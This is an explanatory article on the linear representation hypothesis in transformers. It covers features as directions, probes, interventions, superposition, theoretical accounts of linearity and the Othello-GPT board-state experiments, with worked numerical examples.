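# The weak linear representation hypothesis and the difficulty of finding known algorithms in small transformers

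## Features, directions and circuits in a transformer

An artificial neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, transforms that list through a series of layers, and converts the final list into an output. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the network represents properties of the input as fixed directions in the space of such lists, and how far a list extends along a direction indicates how strongly that property is present. The weak form of the hypothesis covers some or many of the properties a network uses, and the strong form covers all or nearly all.

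The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. People design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, and nobody writes down the method those weights carry out. An early reason to look for directions came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" came into wide use much later. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 16 papers that used it up to the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025.

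Much of the detailed work is on small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Small transformers have the same parts as large ones.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and scores every token that could come next. Suppose researchers train a very small transformer to name the larger of two numbers. Given "3", "8" and "=", it should score "8" highest. The weights described below are invented for illustration, and a trained network may work differently, but real transformers have the same components.

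The first part is the embedding, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vectors for "3", "8" and "=" and adds information about each token's position. Each of the three resulting vectors, one per position, is the start of a residual stream, the running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The residual stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

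Each transformer layer makes two additions to the stream. If h is the stream before the layer, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. At any depth, therefore, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. (Most transformers also rescale the vector before each step. Elhage and colleagues leave this out of their analysis, as it complicates the algebra without changing much else.)

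Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To work out how much "=" should draw on "3", the head multiplies matching entries of the query at "=" and the key at "3" and adds up the products. It divides this sum, called the dot product, by the square root of the head's dimension to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the scores for "3", "8" and "=" are 5, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.99, 0.007 and 0.007. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "=", which in effect copies the 3 there. A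 second head can do the same for the 8.

The query and key matrices of an attention head determine which positions it reads from. Separately, as Elhage and colleagues stress, the value and output matrices determine what information it moves and how it writes that information.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂:

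MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. The entries after σ are the layer's neurons. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. This small nonlinearity is enough for the task at hand, since the larger of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b). For 3 and 8 the neuron computes ReLU(−5) = 0 and the answer stays 8. For 9 and 8 it computes ReLU(1) = 1, and the answer becomes 9.

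Finally, the unembedding multiplies the stream at the last position by another matrix to produce one logit, or score, for each token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the stream holds the answer m along some direction, the unembedding could give each candidate k the logit km − k²/2, which is highest when k = m. With m = 8, the logits for 7, 8 and 9 are 31.5, 32 and 31.5, so the model outputs "8".

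### Features as directions

An activation is the vector a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate quantity in the computation, that the activation may represent. For example, "the first number is 3" and "the difference between the two numbers" are both features.

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "feature" beyond this. Lee and colleagues use the word for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate in activations. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve it for units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and affect what the network does with it. The definition matters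 because a network can look linear under one choice of features and nonlinear under another.

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. Take an activation with only three dimensions, and suppose that the model stores the first number along u = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the second along v = (0, 1, 0). Both vectors have length 1 and they are at right angles. With the inputs 3 and 8, the activation is

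h = 3u + 8v = (1.8, 8, 2.4)

The dot product with u gives the first number, 0.6 × 1.8 + 0 × 8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3, and the dot product with v gives the second, 8. Adding 6u to the vector gives (5.4, 8, 7.2), which changes the first number from 3 to 9 and leaves the second at 8. The MLP neuron described above has input weights u − v, so it computes the difference of the two numbers with a single dot product.

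"Linear" here describes only how the activations represent a feature, not how the network computes it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, a network might need several layers to work out which number is larger and then write the result along a single direction. They also suggest that networks are likely to represent features as directions because most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which can read a feature directly if it lies along a direction.

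The first number is spread over the first and third entries of h, so no single entry equals it. This is normal in the residual stream. The individual axes there have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically. The axes do have special meaning in the hidden part of an MLP layer, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but even there many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

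One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. Only three directions can be at right angles to one another in three dimensions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows roughly exponentially with the dimension. In the toy experiment of Elhage and colleagues, a small network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. It stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were active most of the time, but stored the other three as well when each feature was rarely active.

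Superposition causes interference between features. With five evenly spaced directions in a plane, a feature with value 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and adding a small negative constant beforehand removes the 0.31s, provided that few features are active at once. It is less certain that large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has room for every feature.

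### Probes, interventions and circuits

The directions were given in the invented example, but researchers have to find them in a trained network. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor trained to predict a feature from activations. For the number model, one would run several thousand prompts, record the activation at "=" for each, and fit the direction whose dot product with the activation best predicts the first number. If the direction also predicts the number on prompts not used in the fit, the feature is linearly readable at that point. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could itself calculate the feature from other information in the activation, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

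A linear probe can perfectly decode information that has no effect on the model's output. Lee and colleagues argue that research on the hypothesis often confuses the claim that a feature becomes linearly readable with the claim that the rest of the network uses it. Evidence for the second claim requires an intervention, which is a change to activations or weights during a run.

Adding 6u, as above, is an intervention. If the model uses u to hold the first number, its answer should change from 8 to 9. If the answer stays at 8, the model gets the first number from elsewhere, or the probe has found a by-product.

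Two other kinds are common. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on an unrelated input. Removing the head that copies the first number should leave the model unable to answer "9 8 =" while "3 8 =" may still come out right. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another, and Bereska and Gavves set out the procedure in four steps:

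1. Run the model on a clean input, such as a text about the Colosseum in Rome, and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input that differs in the relevant respect, such as a text about the Eiffel Tower in Paris.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace one activation with the stored one.
4. Check the output. If the prediction changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the replaced activation carries information that matters for the location.

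The conclusion one can draw depends on the direction of the swap. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted run identifies components that are sufficient to restore the behaviour, even if others could also restore it, while patching the other way identifies components that the behaviour needs. Both can mislead, because an artificial activation can push the network into a state that no real input produces, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to the component under study. Also, when researchers remove one component, others sometimes compensate, making the removed one seem less important than it was.

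A circuit is a subset of a network's components and their connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. In the number model, the proposed circuit would be the two copying heads, the neuron that computes ReLU(a − b), and the weights that turn the result into logits. One test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the answers stay the same. Claiming to have found a circuit is stronger than claiming to have found a direction, because it covers the steps of the computation as well as the quantities that pass between them.

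### Why researchers chose algorithmic tasks

Reverse engineering a full language model in this way was not feasible when the work began. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers and must predict text of every kind. Elhage and colleagues therefore started with the simplest models they could, transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They had much less success understanding MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work.

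A related approach simplified the task as well as the model. Researchers trained small transformers on problems with textbook solutions, such as modular addition (addition in which the result wraps around, as on a clock face). Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had analysed a modular addition network, argued that such models are easier to interpret because they are tiny, have only one thing to learn rather than everything about language, and are trained on data that follow a rule the researcher knows exactly. He considered them good for practice and for testing methods, since a way of checking explanations is easier to validate on a problem whose answer is already known.

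A task with two numbers below 100 has only 10,000 possible prompts, so a researcher can run all of them and compare a proposed explanation with the network on every one. This is impossible for English text. But Nanda did not expect the networks to resemble ordinary computer programs. He advised researchers to imagine setting the weights by hand, since networks tend to learn parallel solutions built from linear algebra, and to assume that their first hypotheses would be wrong in important ways.

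Do these networks store their features along directions? If they do, can a researcher use this to recover the algorithm?

The question about the algorithm proved harder, as the number model illustrates. A network could copy both numbers and compare them in the MLP layer, or it could use a single attention head whose score for each number is the number itself. For 3 and 8, over 99% of the attention then goes to the 8, and the head copies it. Both designs give the right answer, and in both a linear probe can read each number at its own position. Knowing the rule for the task therefore doesn't establish which method the network uses. Interventions can narrow the possibilities, but a trained network may combine several methods. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find a computation that affects the output and still miss others that contribute to it.

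## The weak and the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis

Word vectors provided early evidence for linear features, but the evidence did not generalise well. Researchers tested the vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" They subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and took as the answer the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly got 75% of such questions right, but Lee and colleagues note that its accuracy fell below 30% on BATS, a larger set of analogies from 2016. Researchers disagreed about why the method worked for some relations between words and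 failed for others.

The modern claim comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues wrote that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. This could mean some features or all of them. In 2024, interpretability researcher Lewis Smith separated the two readings into a weak form (some or many features) and a strong form (all or nearly all).

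Smith thought that considerable evidence supported the weak form and that the strong form was much more speculative. Finding many features that lie along directions does not show that all features do, especially when the methods for finding them look only for directions. Some researchers had suggested making a model safe by cataloguing all its features and checking each one. This works only if the strong form is true, but the weak form is enough for finding particular worrying features.

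### Smith's doubts about the strong form

Researchers usually build such catalogues with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A larger dictionary does not always explain the model better. For example, a model could use six directions to represent three colours and three shapes, adding "red" to "triangle" to represent a red triangle. A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary could instead learn nine directions, one for each combination. Its description of the activations would be accurate, but it would hide that the model handles colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, the dictionary could hold one direction for every training example.

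Smith's next example was the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. The counter has a simple role in the program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. A network might well store such a variable along a direction, but nobody could work out its meaning by the usual method of collecting the texts that activate it. This is an argument against the further assumption that each direction has a meaning one can understand in isolation, not against the strong form itself, and Smith distinguished the two.

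The more fundamental doubt came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A formula in a spreadsheet cell is represented explicitly. A system represents a rule tacitly if it behaves as though it knew the rule but doesn't store it anywhere. Dennett argued that tacit representation must exist because explicit representation alone would lead to an infinite regress. A chess player may have an explicit mental picture of the board but still has to use it to choose a move, and if this required a further inner representation, the process would never end.

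Smith applied this to AlphaZero, a chess program that combines neural networks with a search through possible continuations. If AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a very deep search found that the move had a better expected result, the reason may not exist in any single vector. A direction could record the decision, but it would not explain why AlphaZero made it.

This is an argument about what is possible, not evidence about language models, and Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in their weights. A defender of the strong form could also reply that tacit knowledge is not a feature. The strong form would then still hold, but it would cover less of the computation. The possibility of tacit knowledge matters for small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks because a network could store both of its input numbers along directions while the rule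 for combining them exists only in the weights.

Experiments have since produced counterexamples to the claim that all features lie along directions. Lee and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a recurrent network (an older type that processes a sequence one step at a time) encoded token position in concentric layers, like an onion. Lee and colleagues also cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

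### A version of the hypothesis that can fail

Lee and colleagues object that the weak form can hardly be called a hypothesis, because no counterexample can refute it. A single feature that isn't represented linearly would refute the claim that all features are, but defenders of the weak form can always reply that they only claimed some are. Taken literally, the weak form needs only one clear example, so it is true but not very informative. The claim that many features are represented linearly is more informative, but nobody has proposed a threshold for "many".

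A result about one feature also doesn't carry over to another, even if the two share a name. For example, one study of gender compared words such as "king" and "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences about nurses. Models also keep changing. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where researchers keep collecting evidence about the same universe.

In 2024 Park and colleagues proposed a more precise version, which Lee and colleagues call the causal form. It applies to concepts for which there are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". According to this version, the difference vectors of all the pairs for a concept lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector to the activation can change it. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable inner product (a generalised dot product) unifies these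 three claims.

The causal form is hard to apply to a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite to pair it with, and its proof covers only the last layer of the model. Park and colleagues also reported that vectors for independent concepts were orthogonal, but this is weaker evidence than it seemed, because even random vectors are nearly orthogonal when there are many dimensions.

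The definition that Lee and colleagues propose begins by fixing a model M, a location l in the model, a feature f and a distribution D of inputs. The specification of the feature has to include its correct value y_f(x) for each input x, a loss function ℓ_f that measures how wrong a reading is, and a tolerance ε. Let emb(x) be the activation at l. The model linearly represents the feature if there are a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

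E_{x∼D} [ ℓ_f( W emb(x) + b, y_f(x) ) ] ≤ ε

In words, a linear map that is the same for every input recovers the feature from the activation with an average error of at most ε.

The claim that the model uses the feature is separate, and to test it, a researcher must also specify an intervention I_f that changes the feature's value in the activation. The model uses the representation if replacing emb(x) with I_f(emb(x)) changes the output as a real change in the feature would.

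In the invented number model, l could be the residual stream at "=", D could be all pairs of numbers below 100, and y_f(x) could be the first number. Then W is the direction u, b is zero, and adding 6u is one possible I_f.

Under this definition, a claim that a particular feature is linearly represented in a particular place can be false, but the researcher still has important choices to make, such as how to express the feature in numbers. Seven points on a circle fail the test if the feature is a single number from 1 to 7, but pass if it is a pair of coordinates. The test also needs inputs that were not used to fit W, because with fewer inputs than dimensions, a linear map can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

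### Why it is not enough to separate two groups

Many studies of yes-or-no features report how accurately a linear probe classifies inputs. Perfect accuracy means that the feature is linearly separable, i.e. there is a direction along which every input with the feature gives a higher reading than every input without it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, argue that linear separability is too lenient a criterion, because a later layer may be unable to make much use of such a feature. They call this criterion "weak linear representation", which is unrelated to Smith's weak form. They prefer to require a reading within ε of 1 whenever the feature is present and within ε of 0 whenever it is absent.

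Features that meet this stricter condition can serve as inputs to further computation. For example, suppose the model can read two features with an error of at most 0.1, and let s be the sum of the two readings. Two ReLU neurons, ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), are then enough to compute both the AND and the OR of the two features.

| Features present | s | AND: ReLU(s − 1) | OR: ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) |
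|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| One | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Both | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1 |

Both results are correct to within 0.2, so the next layer can use them in the same way. But the error has doubled, and it would keep growing over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore designed extra layers that shrink the errors again.

Linear separability does not guarantee that an MLP layer can compute a clean AND of two features. Suppose the activation can be any point (x₁, x₂) in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The first feature is present when x₁ > 0 and the second when x₂ > 0, so a linear probe can classify each perfectly. Both features are present at (0.001, 0.5), but only the second is present at (−0.001, 0.5). A clean AND would have to be about 1 at the first point and about 0 at the second, though they are only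 0.002 apart. An MLP layer's weights limit how steeply its output can change, and such pairs of points can be arbitrarily close together, so no fixed set of weights can compute a clean AND on the whole square.

Hänni and colleagues conclude from this example that no direction can separate the AND after one MLP layer, whatever its width. This is slightly too strong, because a ReLU layer can compute the smaller of the two coordinates, x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is positive exactly when both features are present. At the two points above, this gives 0.001 and −0.001, so the AND is separable, but the gap is as small as before.

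In the same paper, Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features readable with small error, if few features are active at once. The layer is untrained, so it can't have learned these combinations for any purpose. A probe on a trained network could likewise find a combination that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result might explain why Marks (2024) could read arbitrary XORs (whether exactly one of two things is true) from the activations of language models.

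### Storing a feature and reading it back

The number model used the same vector u to store the first number and to read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as separate roles. A network stores features linearly if its activation is a sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where z₁ to z_m are the values of the m features and a₁ to a_m are fixed vectors. It makes them linearly accessible if, for each feature i, there is a probe vector b_i whose dot product with h is close to z_i.

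A feature's probe vector need not point the same way as the vector that stores it. Take two features, "cat" and "happy", stored along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). These directions are not at right angles. If cat has the value 2 and happy the value 3, then

h = 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4)

The dot product of h with cat's storage vector is 3.8 instead of the correct 2, because it includes part of happy. Cat's probe vector (1, −0.75) gives 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, because it is orthogonal to happy's storage vector. Similarly, happy's probe vector (0, 1.25) is orthogonal to cat's storage vector and gives the correct value of 3. The difference between storage and probe vectors also matters for interventions. Adding cat's storage vector (1, 0) to h raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged, but adding cat's probe vector would lower the happy reading by about 0.94.

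Garg and colleagues then asked how many dimensions a layer needs to hold m features when at most k are active at once. The answer depends on how later computation reads the features. If any method is allowed, older results in signal processing show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. The method they use searches all the combinations of features that could have produced the activation for the one with the smallest total size, which a single layer has no obvious way of doing. If each feature has to be read with a dot product, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of k.

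For a million features with 100 active at once, dropping all constants and using natural logarithms, the formulas give the following.

| Readout | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, enough | k log(m/k) | about 900 |
| Linear, at least | (k² / log k) log(m/k) | about 20,000 |
| Linear, enough | k² log m | about 140,000 |

These figures show how the formulas scale and are not real requirements, because the constants can be large. Following the proof of the upper bound literally, with errors kept below 0.5, would take about 2.2 million dimensions, and it would be simpler to give each feature its own dimension. The lower bound for low-error readings also assumes more features than the example has, but Garg and colleagues state the same bound for yes-or-no features whenever k is less than the square root of m, which is true in the example.

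For a fixed number of active features, the number of features a layer can store and read linearly grows exponentially with its dimension, so superposition is compatible with linear readout. But when many features are active at once, linear readout requires a much larger dimension than nonlinear readout does. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe hardly helps, because Garg and colleagues proved that the lower bound on the required dimension still applies.

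A network could therefore store all its features linearly even if no linear probe can recover some of them. Even when a sum of directions reproduces the activations, the next layer may not be able to read each feature in one step.

### Theories of why linear features arise

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces linearity to the task of predicting the next token. In the paper's simplified model of language, each token corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether it is royal and whether it is female. The context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open. The network represents a context x by a vector f(x) just before the unembedding, and the logit for a token y is the dot product of f(x) and the token's unembedding vector g(y).

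Consider "king" and "queen". Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, so

log [ p(king | x) / p(queen | x) ] = f(x) · ( g(king) − g(queen) )

The same equation holds for "man" and "woman". If gender is independent of the other concepts, then in any context that leaves gender open, the ratio of the male word's probability to the female word's is the same for both pairs, so the two dot products are equal. For them to be equal in every such context, g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) must be the same vector, apart from any component orthogonal to the vectors of all these contexts.

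Concepts in real language are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues added an argument about training. When a context determines the gender, the model has to push the probability of the wrong word towards zero. This resembles a classification task for which gradient descent, the standard training method, is known to converge on one direction. Using a simplified loss and holding the context vectors fixed, they proved that the difference vectors for different word pairs would all line up with that direction. Simulated data from their model also produced linear features.

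*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) summarises a related explanation for more abstract concepts, from Ravfogel and colleagues (2025). True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Tracking truth therefore helps a model predict text, and in controlled experiments on artificial data this pattern was enough for a linear representation of truth to form.

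Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look instead at the architecture. The unembedding and the value and output matrices of attention heads are all linear maps. If a component reads a feature as w · h, any part of h at right angles to w has no effect on what it reads, so all the relevant information must lie along w in every context.

The proof is sound, but it assumes much of what we want to explain. Saurez and colleagues define their features as those a linear map can recover, so the theorem does not show that a network's features must be linearly recoverable. An MLP layer, for example, applies a nonlinear function to its input and can respond to combinations of features that no single dot product captures.

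In their more informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced the linear unembedding with a small MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random starting weights, the network's representations of the numbers formed a regular pattern, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. Learning the task therefore does not guarantee that the answer is linearly accessible. That depends at least partly on how the network has to read out the answer.

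Both accounts treat linearity as something a feature either has or lacks, but Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, treat it as a matter of degree. Using red and blue squares and circles, they measure the difference vector between squares and circles separately for each colour. The cosine similarity α of the two vectors is 1 if the network represents shape in exactly the same way for both colours. A shape probe trained only on red objects makes fewer mistakes on blue ones as α increases.

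For a network without nonlinear functions, Yang and colleagues derived how α changes throughout training. It ends at

α = ( 1 − √(ν_x ν_y) ) / ( 1 + √(ν_x ν_y) )

Here ν_x measures how strongly shape and colour interact in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the outputs the network has to produce. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. If the network has to report shape and colour as two separate labels, ν_y is zero and α reaches 1.

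Nonlinear functions lower the alignment. Yang and colleagues proved that the alignment is weaker after ReLU than before, and found evidence of the same pattern in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3. In an image network they trained, α did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1. Real networks seldom have perfectly linear features, even when a probe works well.

### The evidence, and where in the network it comes from

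The largest body of evidence comes from linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used them to read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from the activations of two families of language models. Other researchers have read the sentiment of film reviews, political perspective, truthfulness and, in a small model trained on Othello moves, the state of the board. These results show that the information is linearly readable, the first half of the definition by Lee and colleagues.

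Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of evidence because researchers don't specify in advance which features to look for. They have found interpretable directions in models ranging from very small ones to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model from 2024. But their design assumes that activations are sums of directions, so they are not a neutral test of that assumption.

Only steering gives direct evidence about whether a model uses a feature. When Templeton and colleagues (2024) increased the activation of one direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. Researchers have also shifted text from negative to positive sentiment and made it less toxic by adding a vector to the activations. These experiments show that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it or that it uses no other information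 about the feature.

The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues apply to the last layer, just before the unembedding, but probing and steering usually work best in the middle of the network. One study of truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and other traits in a 28-layer model got its best results at layer 15. Researchers have found nonlinear representations most often in the last layer, where the proofs would lead one to expect linear ones. The architectural argument also covers the middle layers, because attention heads occur throughout the network, but it applies only to features that these heads read linearly. Lee and colleagues regard the mismatch between theory and evidence as an open problem.

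A further set of results concerns the conditions under which linear structure appears. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They took the activation s for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and the final activation o from which the model predicts "trumpet", and approximated everything that happens in between by

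o ≈ Ws + b

with the same W and b for every musician. This is a broader sense of "linear" than a single direction, because W is a whole matrix that maps one set of activations to another. To test the approximation, they measured how often they could edit the activation for one musician so that the model predicted another's instrument, for instance changing "trumpet" to "guitar".

Earlier work had found that this kind of approximation held for over 80% of countries and their largest cities but for less than 30% of stars and their constellations. Merullo and colleagues found that the difference was closely related to how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. Across relations, this frequency had a correlation of 0.82 with the success rate of the edits, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object alone.

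There also seemed to be a frequency threshold. Edits succeeded over 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had each appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training Merullo and colleagues could follow across checkpoints, it made no difference whether the pairs reached the threshold early or late.

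Some relations below the threshold were also linear, and three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on model size. Frequency also differs from how well a model knows a relation. Lee and colleagues note that models can learn a relation well, such as which person runs which company, even when the linear approximation fails. We don't yet know whether frequent co-occurrence causes linear structure or only accompanies it.

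## The board state in a model trained on Othello moves

Some of the clearest evidence for linear features in a small transformer comes from Othello, a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc has to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap anything has to pass.

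In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a list of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, such as "C5". The input contained no rules, colours or information about which squares are neighbours. In the 20 million training games, both players chose at random among the legal moves, so learning good play would not have helped the model predict them. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

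The model had not simply memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Probing for the colour of each square

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation after a given move. Always answering "empty" would be right 53% of the time. Linear probes were right 77% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, not much better than the 71% to 73% they achieved on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons reached 98.3%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not linearly.

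*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe, rather than the model, computed the board state. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of probe reached only about 75% accuracy on an untrained network. Training must have added useful information to the activations, but the probe could still have combined simpler features to work out the colours of the discs.

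### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but relabelled each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes could read the board almost perfectly.

| Probe | Accuracy in Li and colleagues | Accuracy in Nanda and colleagues |
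|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 76.9–79.6% | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 88.7–98.3% | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 90.9–99.6% |

The ranges cover different layers. The 62.2% and 63.4% come from the embedding, before any layer has run, and the linear colour probes stayed close to 75% after that.

The layer at which the new probes reached 99% is less clear. Lee and colleagues give the fourth layer of a seven-layer model, but the model has eight layers. Nanda and colleagues' notation also implies the fourth layer, but that part of their table is probably shifted by one, because otherwise the probes would have read 90.9% of the board from the embedding, which contains only the latest move and its position in the list. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives nearly the same figures for an eight-layer model, with 90.8%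 at the first layer and 99.1% at the fifth.

A short game shows why the labels matter. At the start, D4 and E5 are black and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which turns D5 black. White replies with C4, which turns D4 white and leaves D5 black.

| Position | Disc on D5 | Player to move | D5 by player |
|---|---|---|---|
| After black plays C5 | black | white | yours |
| After white plays C4 | black | black | mine |

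Suppose one direction in the activation gives r = 1 when the disc on D5 is "mine" and r = −1 when it is "yours", and another gives t = 1 when black is to move and t = −1 when white is. Then (r, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for a black disc, and (−1, 1) or (1, −1) for a white one. A linear probe computes w₁r + w₂t + b, where w₁, w₂ and b are constants. Its two possible outputs for a black disc add up to 2b, and so do its two for a white disc, so it can't give both black cases a higher output than both white ones.

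The colour depends on the product of r and t, which a nonlinear probe can recover easily. For example, ReLU(r + t) + ReLU(−r − t) is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The nonlinear probes may have learned a similar function.

In this example, the colour becomes linear again if the probe is given only positions with black to move, because t is then constant. Whether a feature is linear therefore depends on the inputs as well as the labels. The example also explains why the linear colour probes were as accurate as they were. Whose turn it is does not affect whether a square is empty, and a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours of the others would be about 76% accurate.

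An accuracy of 99% could be misleading if most of the board were easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. The linear mine/yours probe closed 92% of the gap above this baseline, so it reads the effects of the flips.

### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" during a run by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. They then checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board.

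In the game above, white can answer C5 with C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were white instead of black, C6 would be illegal, and B5, D3 and F5 would be legal. A successful edit of D5 should therefore remove C6 from the predictions and add B5, D3 and F5.

If the altered board has N legal moves, the error is the number of illegal moves among the model's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues averaged this error over 1,000 cases and compared their method with Li and colleagues' method, which used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched the desired board.

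| Change to one square | No edit | Gradient descent with nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change its owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Make it empty | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues had also tested their edits on 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach. The edits reduced the average error from 2.59 to 0.06, which memorised games can't explain. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) later repeated the linear edits with near-perfect results.

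Nanda and colleagues found that the linear edits worked only when made at enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that later layers partly undo the edits. In either case, the representation of the board at one layer does not fully control the output.

### A successful prediction or a redefined feature

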